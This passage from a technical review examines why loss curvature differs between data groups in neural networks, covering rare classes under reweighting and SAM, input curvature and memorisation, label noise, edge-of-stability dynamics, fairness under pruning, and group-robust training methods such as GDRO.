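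They trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs. From epoch 160, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to the size of its class, so that every class counted equally. They then computed a separate Hessian for each class on its training images. The Hessian averaged over all the images and the Hessian of the most common class both had almost no negative eigenvalues, as at an ordinary minimum. But the Hessian of a class with 83 images had many negative eigenvalues and a much higher top eigenvalue. This doesn't show up in the average Hessian because those 83 images make up only 0.7 percent of the data.

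Rangwani and colleagues summarise the shape of each class's loss with the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\right|,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, usually a negative one. If the eigenvalues range from −2 to 100, the ratio is 0.02, and if they range from −40 to 100, it is 0.4. The ratio stayed low for common classes. For two of the rare classes and one of medium size, it started to rise when the reweighting began. Before that point, the loss on rare classes was high, so negative curvature could simply mean that the network had not finished learning them. After reweighting, their loss and gradients were small, and Rangwani and colleagues conclude that the network had settled at a saddle point of the rare classes' loss.

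The total loss can curve upwards in a direction where one class's loss curves downwards, so this doesn't mean that training had stopped at a saddle of the loss it was minimising. In the earlier two-weight example with a 1 percent minority, the minority's ratio was 0.92 at an exact minimum of the overall loss. But the minority's gradient was large in that example, and Rangwani and colleagues found small gradients.

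The number of images also affects the measured curvature. If two examples each have curvature 1, but in perpendicular directions, the top eigenvalue is 1 for either example alone and 0.5 for their average. Averages over fewer examples tend to have a higher top eigenvalue and a lower smallest one, even if the examples come from the same class. This could explain some of the contrast between 83 images and 5,000. Measuring the common class on random subsets of 83 images would show how much. The effect can't explain why the ratio rose at epoch 160, because the number of images in each class did not change.

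### What SAM did for the rare classes

Rangwani and colleagues argue that SAM can move the weights away from such saddles. They analyse a simplified SAM whose uphill step is $\rho$ times the gradient. To first order, this multiplies the part of the gradient that lies along the most negatively curved direction by $1+\rho\lambda_{\min}$, and so its square by

$$(1+\rho\lambda_{\min})^2 .$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and $\lambda_{\min}=-10$, the factor is 16, which should speed up the escape. But the factor exceeds 1 only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below $-2/\rho$, which is −4 here. For milder negative curvature, SAM shrinks that part of the gradient, and at $\lambda_{\min}=-2$ it becomes zero. The argument therefore applies only to strongly curved saddles or a large $\rho$. In the experiments with reweighting, raising $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.8 increased accuracy on the rare classes from about 63 percent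 to about 73 percent, although the largest values of $\rho$ reduced accuracy on common classes.

The table gives test accuracy in percent on the reduced CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.7 |
| SAM | 93.3 | 74.1 | 51.7 | 73.1 |
| Reweighting | 91.6 | 74.1 | 61.4 | 75.5 |
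| Reweighting and SAM | 91.4 | 78.0 | 73.1 | 80.6 |

When Rangwani and colleagues combined SAM with reweighting, SAM added 11.7 points for the rare classes, but it added nothing without reweighting. Without reweighting, the rare classes barely affect the average loss, so SAM does little to flatten the loss on them. The benefit grew with the imbalance, from 3.9 points when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest to 15.6 points when it was 200 times the size. It was smaller on larger datasets, at 6.5 points for an imbalanced version of ImageNet and 3.2 for iNaturalist.

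After training with SAM and reweighting, the rare classes had much less negative curvature, as the saddle explanation predicts. Two other methods, which add noise during training and so should also help the weights leave a saddle, raised rare-class accuracy from 61.4 percent to 65.0 and 67.2 percent. But SAM also lowered the top eigenvalue. A network can easily overfit 83 heavily weighted images, and SAM or added noise could help by reducing that overfitting, whether or not there is a saddle. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but they are some of the best evidence that training for flatness can help small groups under a subpopulation shift, provided that the training loss gives those groups enough weight.

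### Single examples

When the group is a single example, researchers have mostly measured input curvature rather than curvature in the weights. Isha Garg and Kaushik Roy reported in 2023 that the training images with the highest input curvature tended to be atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, which are the kinds of images a classifier is most likely to memorise.

In this work, memorisation is the change in a model's expected loss on an example when the example is added to or removed from the training set. A classifier has memorised a photograph of an odd-looking chair if it recognises the chair only when that photograph was in its training data. Measuring memorisation directly requires training many models with and without each example. Work from 2024 showed that input curvature is the main term in an upper bound on memorisation. Input curvature is also one of the strongest signals for working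 out whether an example was in the training data. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 work.

It may seem odd that input curvature can reveal a wrong label. In a rectifier network, the logit is piecewise linear in the input, so away from the kinks between the pieces a two-class classifier's input Hessian is simply

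$$p(1-p)\,\nabla_x z\,\nabla_x z^\top .$$

The label $y$ does not appear here, and it is also absent from the Gauss–Newton part of the weight Hessian. A mislabelled training example can stand out only because the network has learned the wrong label. To fit that label, its output must change over a short distance in the input, which makes $\nabla_x z$ large. This does not happen for new data, because the network has not trained on it, so a confidently wrong prediction could look flat, as it can with weight curvature.

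Sule and colleagues tested input curvature on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images from CelebA or ImageNet and generated 10,000 images with each model. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to the next closest. For each model, they also tracked the squared size of the input Hessian, averaged over images.

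These averages followed memorisation fairly well. On CelebA, the curvature on training images began to rise before copying did, and the curvature on held-out images separated from it at about the time copying accelerated. In the ImageNet models, held-out loss kept falling throughout training, so it did not reveal the copying. Sule and colleagues therefore suggest stopping training when the relative gap between the two curvatures passes a chosen threshold, which would avoid generating thousands of images to check for copies.

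An individual image's curvature was a poor predictor of copying. When copying first began, the copied images had higher curvature on average than the others. But once a CelebA model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

The result does not contradict the work on classifiers, because a classifier's memorisation score depends on the loss, while the copy count depends on how likely the model is to generate an image. Sule and colleagues propose a score closer to the classifier version, which measures how much adding an image to the training set changes the log-probability of generating it. They bound this score using the image's distance from similar images and its curvature under a model trained without that image. Computing that curvature for every image would require a separate training run for each one, so using the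 bound to find the images at risk would take a lot of computation.

### Few groups and many shared differences

Curvature, loss and margin are usually correlated in these measurements. In UTKFace, Others could have been identified as the group most sensitive to weight changes from any one of group size, margin, gradient length or top eigenvalue. This makes it hard to tell whether curvature adds any information beyond the loss, which is much easier to compute.

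The small number of groups makes this worse. To reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 across UTKFace's five ethnic groups, or 0.63 across CIFAR-10's ten classes. A linear formula with a constant and four predictors can fit almost any five groups perfectly, so a regression on group size, loss, margin and curvature could not show which of them matters. Training with ten random seeds makes each group's average more precise but does not add groups.

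Changing one group on purpose is more informative. Nelaturu and colleagues removed 80 percent of the ship images from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The class's gradient length rose from 0.015 to 0.041 and the change in its loss between GPUs rose from 0.017 to 0.046, both by a factor of 2.7. The two measures agree much more closely here than in the comparison between ethnic groups, which suggests that the gradient accounts for a good part of the sensitivity to hardware. Reweighting the rare classes lowered their training loss and raised their test accuracy by 9 points, but the ratio that measures negative curvature rose for some of them.

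## Why curvature differs between groups

In most measurements so far, the groups with the highest curvature were also small, inaccurately classified and close to the decision boundary. A low margin raises curvature through the factor $p(1-p)$, but this does not explain why training puts one group closer to the boundary than another. Other proposed causes are a group's share of the training data, uneven label noise, and how gradient descent behaves once curvature reaches the stability limit.

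### Group size and gradient length

When training has fully converged, the gradient of the average loss is zero. That gradient is the average of the group gradients, weighted by group size. For two groups with 900 and 100 examples,

$$0.9\,g_{\text{large}} + 0.1\,g_{\text{small}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{small}}=-9\,g_{\text{large}} .$$

The two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, and the smaller group's is nine times as long. Tran and colleagues use this argument to explain why pruning tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups, since gradient length is one of the two group-specific quantities in their bound.

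The argument fixes only the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. If the network fits every example exactly, both gradients are zero, so the strict inequality that Nelaturu and colleagues state for two groups fails. If the network almost fits every example, the ratio can still be nine while both gradients are too short to matter.

Weight decay, which both teams used, also changes the ratio, because the group gradients then have to cancel the penalty's gradient as well as one another. Nelaturu and colleagues set weight decay to 0.0005, so if the weights had a total length of 30, for example, the penalty's gradient would have length 0.015. In their UTKFace network, the largest group's gradient multiplied by its share of the data is only about 0.021, so the penalty may not be negligible.

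The argument depends on a group's weight in the training loss, not on how many examples it has. If training counts each of the 100 examples nine times, the two gradients have equal length. This fits a result from Tran and colleagues. When they trained a network with a penalty on differences between the groups' losses, the groups' gradient lengths became more equal, and so did their average distances to the decision boundary.

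### More than two groups

With three or more groups, size no longer determines which gradient is longest. Suppose the groups make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data and the network fits the smallest one exactly. That group's gradient is zero, and the other two cancel when weighted by group size, so the middle group has the longest gradient.

Nelaturu and colleagues give a theorem for any number of groups. They assume that the angle between every two group gradients is below 90 degrees, and conclude that the smallest group has the longest gradient. But the proof also requires the weighted gradients to sum to zero, and the two conditions contradict each other. Write $\alpha_j$ for the share of group $j$ and take the inner product of the sum with the first group's gradient:

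$$\alpha_1\|g_1\|^2+\sum_{j\neq 1}\alpha_j\,g_1^\top g_j = 0 .$$

If all the angles between the gradients are below 90 degrees, every term on the left is positive and the total can't be zero. Both conditions can hold only if every gradient is zero, in which case the angles are undefined. Even with only two groups, the gradients are 180 degrees apart, which violates the assumption that the angles are below 90 degrees.

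The theorem is easy to repair, because the proof uses the assumption only for pairs that leave out the smallest group. Its gradient is

$$g_{\min}=-\sum_{a\neq\min}\frac{n_a}{n_{\min}}\,g_a ,$$

where $n_a$ is the size of group $a$. Adding vectors that are all within 90 degrees of one another gives a vector at least as long as each of them. The smallest group's gradient is therefore at least $n_a/n_{\min}$ times as long as that of any other group $a$, which is a stronger conclusion than the original one.

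The measured gradients are consistent with the repaired theorem. In UTKFace, it requires the gradient for Others to be at least 6 times as long as the gradient for White faces, and the measured ratio was 21. In CelebA, it requires a ratio of roughly 50 between blond men and non-blond women, and the measured ratio was 125. However, the theorem now assumes that the gradients of all the larger groups agree and only the smallest group's gradient disagrees. Nelaturu and colleagues support their angle assumption by citing work on multi-task learning, so someone still needs to check whether the larger groups' gradients agree in these datasets.

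Group size can't be the only cause of unequal gradients. In the balanced version of CIFAR-10, every class has 5,000 training images, yet gradient length still differs between classes, and classes with longer gradients tend to be more sensitive to a change of hardware.

The test in which Nelaturu and colleagues removed 80 percent of the ship images is stronger evidence because it deliberately changed the size of one group. Pooling all the other classes into one group gives an exact two-group comparison. If training converges, the ship gradient should go from 9 times the length of the pooled gradient to 45 times. The ship gradient itself grew by a factor of 2.7, which is consistent with this fivefold increase in the ratio if the pooled gradient shrank by almost half.

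### From gradients to curvature

None of this involves the Hessian. Tran and colleagues found in all their experiments that groups with larger gradient norms also had larger top Hessian eigenvalues. However, they describe the link as "mainly empirical", and proving it would require further assumptions.

The earlier one-feature classifier, with a 99 percent majority and a 1 percent minority, is a counterexample. Its group gradients have lengths 0.01 and 0.99, so their ratio is 99, as expected from the size argument. But both groups have a curvature of 0.0099. A difference in group size can therefore produce a large difference in gradients and none in curvature.

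In the version with two weights, by contrast, the minority's top eigenvalue was 13 times the majority's. Group size can thus affect curvature indirectly. A small group has little weight in the loss, so training leaves it with larger errors, and those errors can raise its top eigenvalue if the logit curves enough. How much they raise it depends on the network.

The ship experiment doesn't test this step, because Nelaturu and colleagues report the class's gradient and its sensitivity to hardware but not its curvature before and after the change. Someone repeating the experiment should measure that curvature, using the same number of images for each class because the number affects the top eigenvalue.

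### Uneven label noise

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. When the labels are noisy, the batch gradients vary even at a minimum of the average loss. Several researchers have shown that, with a small learning rate $\eta$, SGD approximately minimises

$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat g_B$ is the gradient of a random batch. Among solutions with the same loss, training drifts towards the one with the smallest batch gradients, which need not be the flattest one.

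Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, calculated the sharpness that results in a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with no rectifiers in between. The correct output is a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the noise may be larger for some outputs than for others. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the noise variance of output $j$, and let $s_j$ be the average squared length of that output's gradient with respect to the weights. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian's trace at a minimum and the average squared batch gradient are

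$$\operatorname{tr}(H)=\sum_j s_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B\|^2\propto\sum_j\sigma_j^2 s_j .$$

If every output has the same noise, the two sums are proportional and SGD settles at the flattest minimum. If one output is noisier, its sensitivity counts for more in the second sum. Training then reduces that output's sensitivity, even if another output's sensitivity rises by more.

In a two-layer network with two independent inputs of variance 1 and two outputs that should each copy one input, the flattest minimum has $s_1=s_2=4$ and a trace of 8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first output and 10 on the second, SGD ends with $s_1=15.8$ and $s_2=3.0$, according to Xu and colleagues' solution. The noise-weighted sum is then 313, compared with 404 at the flattest minimum, but the trace is higher, at 18.7. The table gives the trace that their formula predicts for other amounts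 of noise, relative to the trace at the flattest minimum.

| Ratio of the two noise levels | Two layers | Very many layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 18 | 26 |

Xu and colleagues use the noise ratio itself to approximate the result for deep networks. When the ratio is large, the growth is proportional to it, but the approximation is about four times too high.

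In this model, the data distribution determines the final sharpness, whatever the starting weights. Sharpness rises during training if it starts below that final value and falls if it starts above it, so one can't tell whether SGD favours flat solutions by watching sharpness change during a run.

Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction outside the linear model. As they made the noise less even, the Hessian trace rose in simple feedforward networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The rise levelled off at extreme noise ratios, which they attribute to training runs too short to reach the sharpest minima. When they switched the linear network from random batches to the full dataset partway through training, the sharpness stopped rising, as the theory predicts. The full-dataset gradient is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't move the network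 toward sharper ones.

These experiments explain the sharpness of a whole network, but not why curvature differs between groups. In the theory, noise varies between outputs but not between sets of examples. The Hessian at a minimum of the loss depends on the inputs and the weights, but not on label noise. Two groups with the same distribution of inputs would therefore have the same curvature, even if one group's labels were noisier.

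The theory applies most directly to groups when each output represents a class. Xu and colleagues remark that class imbalance tends to make label noise uneven and so should sharpen the solution. For example, if the input carries no information about the class, a label that is 1 for a class with share $\alpha$ of the data and 0 otherwise has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This is 0.25 for a class with half the data and about 0.01 for a class with 1 percent. In the worked example, the extra curvature came from the output with less noise, which here would be the rare class's output.

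That would fit the high curvature of rare classes in image classifiers, but this extension is speculative. An output's contribution to the trace over all examples differs from the curvature of the loss on one class's examples. Xu and colleagues report sharpness only for the whole network, not for each class's examples.

In the linear model, the extra curvature from label noise has no effect on OOD error because all the minima compute the same function, as in the rescaling problem. Networks with rectifiers may behave differently, but the experiments measured sharpness, not accuracy on shifted data.

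### How training stays at the edge of stability

The theory of label noise assumes a small learning rate, so it does not cover the edge of stability. When training reaches that edge, the curvature limit affects how quickly different groups' losses fall.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, so the limit $2/\eta$ is 200, and the top eigenvalue has reached 210. Each step multiplies the weights' displacement from the minimum along the top eigenvector by $1-0.01\times210=-1.1$. The weights cross to the other side of the minimum and land 10 percent further from it. On a quadratic loss, these jumps would grow without bound.

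Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained in 2023 why this usually doesn't happen in a neural network. They called the mechanism self-stabilization. The top eigenvalue of a network's loss changes as the weights move, so it has a gradient of its own, $\nabla\lambda_{\max}$. When the weights alternate between a distance $x$ on one side of the valley floor and the same distance on the other, the average of the two loss gradients is approximately

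$$g+\frac{x^2}{2}\,\nabla\lambda_{\max}.$$

Gradient descent therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and more strongly as the jumps grow. Once the top eigenvalue falls below 200, the jumps shrink. The sharpness can then rise again, and the cycle repeats.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, applied this account to groups. Averaged over the cycle, the push towards lower sharpness is $-c\,\nabla\lambda_{\max}$, where $c$ is just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising. To first order, it changes the loss of group $k$ at the rate

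$$-c\;g_k^\top\nabla\lambda_{\max}, \qquad c=-\frac{g^\top\nabla\lambda_{\max}}{\|\nabla\lambda_{\max}\|^2}.$$

A group's loss falls faster if the changes that lower sharpness also lower that loss, and more slowly if they raise it. The single limit on overall curvature can therefore speed up learning for one group and slow it for another.

### Halving the learning rate at the edge

To test this, Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, about 1.8 million weights in all, to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. It used all 10,000 training images at every step, squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. Within the training set, they tracked four groups of 50 images:

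- Typical images were close to the average image of their class.
- Boundary images had nearest neighbours split almost evenly between cars and trucks.
- Displaced images started as typical ones. Kwag and colleagues moved their pixel values away from the other class by three times the difference between the two class averages, which could take the values outside the valid range.
- Mislabelled images were typical images with the wrong label.

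When the top eigenvalue reached 200, the run was split into two copies. One kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other used half the learning rate, which raised the limit to 400, so it left the edge until its top eigenvalue had grown that far. Because a lower learning rate also slows training, the comparison uses points where the two copies had the same learning rate multiplied by number of steps.

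The table shows which groups' losses fell faster in the copy that stayed at the edge. It also shows the squared cosine between each group's gradient and the top eigenvector soon after training reached the edge. A value of 1 means the two are parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Group | Median squared cosine | Loss fell faster at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced images | 0.68 | Yes |
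| Mislabelled images | 0.47 | Yes |
| Boundary images | 0.09 | No |
| Typical images | 0.02 | No |

The two groups most aligned with the steepest direction had lower training loss when training stayed at the edge, and the other two had lower training loss after it left. For the mislabelled images, lower training loss means that the network learned the wrong labels sooner, which is undesirable.

The experiment also changed which group dominated the direction of highest curvature (the top eigenvector). Before training reached the edge, the displaced images' gradient became almost parallel to this eigenvector. In the copy that stayed at the edge, their loss then fell, their alignment weakened, and the eigenvector turned towards the boundary images. In the other copy, the displaced images stayed aligned until the sharpness reached its new limit. A group's role in the top curvature therefore depends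 on the learning rate and the stage of training.

Alignment uses the top eigenvector in place of the theory's gradient of the top eigenvalue. Kwag and colleagues computed both measures for three random seeds. They ranked the groups similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, and agreed on the leading group at 77 percent of the saved points, compared with 25 percent by chance. Alignment is a reasonable substitute early on, when the second eigenvalue is only about half the first.

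Kwag and colleagues also use the squared projection of a group's gradient onto the top eigenvector, which they call curvature influence. Neither measure is the group's own curvature. For squared error on one example with residual $r$, curvature influence equals $2r^2$ times the Gauss–Newton curvature that the example contributes in that direction. An example that the network fits exactly has zero curvature influence, even if it contributes a lot of curvature. The experiment therefore identifies groups with large errors and sensitive outputs, which need not have the largest Hessians.

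### Why direction matters and distance is not enough

The displaced images lie far from the rest of their class, so their distance alone might explain the result. In a control experiment, Kwag and colleagues moved each of these images just as far, but in its own random direction perpendicular to the difference between the class averages. The median distance from the class average was 70.3, compared with 69.4 with the original displacement. The group's alignment with the top eigenvector dropped sharply, its curvature influence fell by a factor of about ten, and the trade-off between groups largely disappeared.

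Curvature differs between groups because gradients in a shared direction add up, while gradients in random directions mostly cancel. Suppose each of 50 examples has a gradient of length $a$. If all the gradients point along the top eigenvector, the squared projection of their average onto that eigenvector is $a^2$. If they point in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, the squared projection is about $a^2/5000$.

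Inputs that are large and similar to one another can also raise curvature directly. In a network with one hidden layer, the output's gradient with respect to an active unit's weights is proportional to the input. The Gauss–Newton curvature from a displaced example therefore grows roughly with the square of its displacement, as long as the same units stay active. When examples share a displacement, their curvature concentrates in one direction. This argument is about pixel values, so it applies less directly to deep convolutional networks.

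Kwag and colleagues examined individual units in a smaller problem with 208 points in two dimensions, eight of them displaced. When the eight points were displaced in the same direction, two hidden units came to respond almost only to them. The two units responded to 88 and 75 percent of the displaced points and to at most 1.5 percent of the others. By the time training reached the edge of stability, the squared error on the displaced points was about 0.0001. When the points were displaced in random directions, the error stayed above 0.03.

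Differences in curvature between groups also depend on the loss function. In a further test, the same network was trained on the same images with cross-entropy instead of squared error. The displaced images' gradient still pointed along the top eigenvector, but it became much shorter as the network grew confident about them, and their influence on curvature fell by orders of magnitude. The mislabelled images, whose errors stayed large, became the only group to gain from the edge of stability. An explanation that works for a network trained with squared error could therefore be wrong about which group is responsible in one trained with cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use.

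### Natural images, more classes and shifted data

Two of the four groups are artificial, so Kwag and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in the 10,000 unaltered images. They compared each image's distance from its class average with how closely its gradient aligned with the top eigenvector. The rank correlation was −0.11 while the sharpness was still rising and 0.39 at the edge of stability. At the edge of stability, then, the gradients of unusual images tended to align more with the top eigenvector, but the relationship is moderate, and the researchers did not test its cause by intervening on the natural images.

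The correlation also changed during training. It peaked when the oscillations were large, then fell and eventually became negative, so late in training the typical images were the more aligned ones. The group Hessians from UTKFace and the imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 come mostly from networks that had finished training, so we can't assume the earlier correlation holds for them.

Which group gains most also depends on the task and the architecture. For cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, the boundary images were furthest from their class averages and gained most. When Kwag and colleagues moved the displaced images by 10 times the difference between the class averages instead of three, the displaced images again gained most. In a small residual network trained on cars and trucks, the mislabelled images gained most.

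The trade-off weakened as the number of classes, drawn from a low-resolution version of ImageNet, increased. With two or three classes, the displaced images gained from staying at the edge, while every other group did better after leaving it. With five or 10, the displaced images also did better after leaving. Several directions are then steep, so the top eigenvector alone describes less of what happens. At 10 classes, the mislabelled images accounted for roughly 25 percent of the gradient length but only 3 percent of the alignment. Realistic classifiers often have many more than 10 classes, so the two-class result may exaggerate the effect.

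Kwag and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on shifted data, using images of cats and dogs. They displaced test images by varying amounts and measured the loss just after the copy with the lower learning rate had reached its new limit. On test images displaced a long way, the copy that had stayed at the edge had the lower loss when the displaced training images dominated the steepest direction, while the copy with the lower learning rate did better when the boundary images dominated.

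A test on 50 boundary images with small harmful changes to their pixels gave the opposite pattern. Staying at the edge of stability helped when boundary images dominated the steepest direction and hurt when displaced images did. The two results fit the idea that staying at the edge improves performance on data resembling whichever group dominates. But each result comes from a single random seed. The shifted test images also moved in the same direction as the displaced training images, so the effect under an unfamiliar shift is unknown.

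### Which causes researchers have tested by intervention

The strength of the evidence depends on whether researchers changed the proposed cause or only observed it, and on what they measured afterwards.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Small group size | Number of ship images | The class's gradient and sensitivity to hardware |
| Uneven label noise | Noise across outputs; batches or full dataset | Sharpness of the whole network |
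| Edge-of-stability dynamics | Learning rate | Each group's training loss and alignment |
| Shared direction of unusual inputs | Direction of displacement | Each group's training loss and alignment |
| Distance of natural images from their class average | Nothing | Correlation with alignment |

None of the interventions in the table shows how a group's own Hessian changed. Rangwani and colleagues come closer, because they found that the Hessians of rare classes changed when reweighting began, but a comparison within one training run can't rule out the effects of other changes over time. Deliberately tightening the decision boundary can raise sharpness in synthetic problems, but that result is also for the whole model rather than individual groups. The evidence for low margins as an explanation consists of a derivation and correlations across a few groups.

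The interventions on training dynamics used small networks, and the groups that gained most were often ones that Kwag and colleagues had constructed. Each constructed group made up 0.5 percent of the data, while a demographic group may make up several percent. Members of a demographic group also need not share one direction in pixel space, and their labels are mostly correct.

A more direct test would vary one demographic group's weight in the loss while keeping its images the same. It would train several networks at each weight and compute the group Hessian on a fixed number of examples. Repeating the test with a lower learning rate would show how much of any difference in curvature depends on the edge of stability.

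## Whether curvature differences explain robustness gaps between groups

A group with high curvature may or may not lose more accuracy than other groups once a network is in use, depending on what changes after training: the groups' shares of the data, the examples within each group, or the weights.

### When only the groups' shares change

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on a large group and 0.8 on a small one. If the groups make up 90 and 10 percent of the data, the average loss is 0.17. If each becomes half of the data, the average rises to 0.45. In general, with old shares $\alpha_g$, new shares $\beta_g$ and group losses $L_g$,

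$$L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}=\sum_g(\beta_g-\alpha_g)\,L_g .$$

The Hessian does not appear in this formula, so two models with these group losses would both get worse by 0.28, even if the small group's top eigenvalue were 2 in one and 2,000 in the other. Their worst-group accuracy would not change.

The formula uses each group's loss on new examples, not on its training examples. A network can fit all 56 training images in the smallest Waterbirds group and still misclassify many new images from that group. Flatness might help predict this gap, but the gap is a matter of ordinary generalization within a group, and it exists before the groups' shares of the data change.

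Curvature could matter more directly in two other cases. If the examples within a group change, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner, the old group losses do not determine the new ones. If the model's weights change, the group's gradient and Hessian determine how much its loss rises, at least for small changes. But researchers test most group-aware flatness methods on shifts in group shares. Better worst-group accuracy in those tests means that training produced a model that was already better on the weak group before the shares changed.

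### Equalising curvature in pruned networks

Tran and colleagues tried to reduce the unequal effects of pruning by changing how the network trains. Their full method requires every group to have the same gradient length and top Hessian eigenvalue as the whole dataset. It adds a penalty for each violation and adjusts the penalties' weights during training. The full method takes more than ten times as long as a relaxed version that only requires the groups to have equal losses. They justify the relaxed version by arguing that groups with similar losses tend to have similar gradients and Hessians.

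The table compares the two versions. Each gap is the best class's accuracy minus the worst class's, calculated from the class accuracies that Tran and colleagues report. All figures are in percentage points or percent.

| Task | Gap, full method | Gap, losses only | Accuracy, full method | Accuracy, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 12.7 | 19.7 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
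| UTKFace, age | 72.8 | 71.4 | 39.5 | 39.0 |
| UTKFace, gender | 4.6 | 2.3 | 85.7 | 85.2 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the full method is fairer, but it is fairer only on the two datasets of digits. On both face tasks, equalising the losses alone gives the smaller gap. Even the result for house numbers is hard to attribute to curvature, because the full method is more accurate on all ten digits and may have trained a better network. The full method also equalises gradients and eigenvalues together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

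In another experiment, a small convolutional network predicted ethnicity from UTKFace photographs. The groups were age ranges rather than the predicted classes, which avoids a problem with the earlier UTKFace results. After 90 percent pruning without mitigation, accuracy was 55.9 percent and the gap between the best and worst age groups was 13.4 points. Equalising the losses after pruning reduced the gap to 5.0 points but also reduced accuracy to 47.2 percent. Equalising them both before and after pruning gave a gap of 7.3 points and an accuracy of 48.4 percent.

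Mitigation narrowed the gap at least partly by lowering the best group's accuracy. Without mitigation, the best group's accuracy was at least the average of 55.9 percent. With mitigation after pruning, it was at most 52.2 percent, the average of 47.2 plus the gap of 5.0. The best group therefore lost at least 3.7 points, while the worst group could have gained or lost accuracy. At 70 percent pruning, both forms of mitigation gave slightly larger gaps than no mitigation.

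In their theory, Tran and colleagues define the unfairness of pruning as the difference between the groups' increases in loss, but in these experiments they report differences in final accuracy. If pruning takes two groups from 90 and 60 percent accuracy to 85 and 55 percent, the reported gap is 30 points even though both groups lost 5 points. A method that shrinks this gap may have helped the weaker group during training without changing its sensitivity to pruning.

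### Adding flatness to worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO) is a training method that uses group labels but no measure of sharpness. It gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, to approximately minimise the worst group's loss. Several newer methods add a flatness term, so comparing them with GDRO gives some idea of what flatness contributes.

Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, propose a method called ASGDRO. Like adaptive SAM, it first moves the weights uphill on the average loss, by a vector $\epsilon^*$ scaled to the size of the weights. It then applies GDRO's weighting to the group losses at the moved weights, which approximates

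$$\min_w\;\max_g\; L_g(w+\epsilon^*) .$$

All groups share the same ascent step, a change to the model's weights that raises the loss. Kim, Lim and Song argue that using a separate step for each group would make comparisons of group sharpness unstable, because the groups' losses can differ so much.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on three datasets, along with the top eigenvalues for the majority and minority groups in Waterbirds. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not.

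| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Majority eigenvalue | Minority eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 990 | 4,894 |
| Adaptive SAM | 72.4 | 43.3 | 61.6 | 972 | 5,475 |
| GDRO | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 131 | 447 |
| ASGDRO | 91.0 | 90.0 | 71.4 | 107 | 342 |

Most of the improvement comes from GDRO. On Waterbirds, GDRO raises worst-group accuracy by 26.9 points and cuts the minority's top eigenvalue by 91 percent, even though it has no flatness term. Adding a flatness term cuts the eigenvalue by another 23 percent but raises accuracy by only 0.4 points. The term raises accuracy more on CelebA and CivilComments, by 2.8 and 1.4 points, but still much less than GDRO does.

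Adaptive SAM makes the loss sharper for the minority on Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy rises by 8.7 points, so worst-group accuracy does not always follow the minority's curvature. A simpler explanation for all the results in the table is that a group's loss and curvature usually fall together when the network learns to classify that group with confidence.

Small differences here are weak evidence. Kim, Lim and Song took the accuracies for ordinary training and GDRO from other papers, so those accuracies probably come from different networks than the ones whose Hessians appear in the table. The eigenvalues may also come from different samples of images. For GDRO, the top eigenvalue over all the data is 353. The top eigenvalue of a weighted average of Hessians cannot exceed the same weighted average of their top eigenvalues, so if the two groups made up the whole dataset, the minority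 would have to be at least 70 percent of it.

Ji, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima*, use a separate uphill move for each struggling group. Their method, G2-SAM, selects the quarter of the groups with the highest losses. For each of these groups, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along that group's gradient $g_a$ and measures the rise in the group's loss. It then minimises the selected groups' average loss plus 0.1 times their average rise. For small $\rho$, the rise is about

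$$\rho\,\|g_a\|+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\frac{g_a^\top H_a\,g_a}{\|g_a\|^2} .$$

At the radius used, 0.05, and with a gradient of length 1, the curvature along the gradient would have to reach 40 before the curvature term equalled the gradient term. The penalty therefore shrinks the gradients of weak groups as well as their curvature, and for many groups the gradient may matter more.

On Waterbirds, G2-SAM had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for GDRO. On CelebA, the figures were 89.7 and 88.9 percent. Both differences are about the size of the standard deviation across three runs. The article's text gives higher figures for G2-SAM than its table does.

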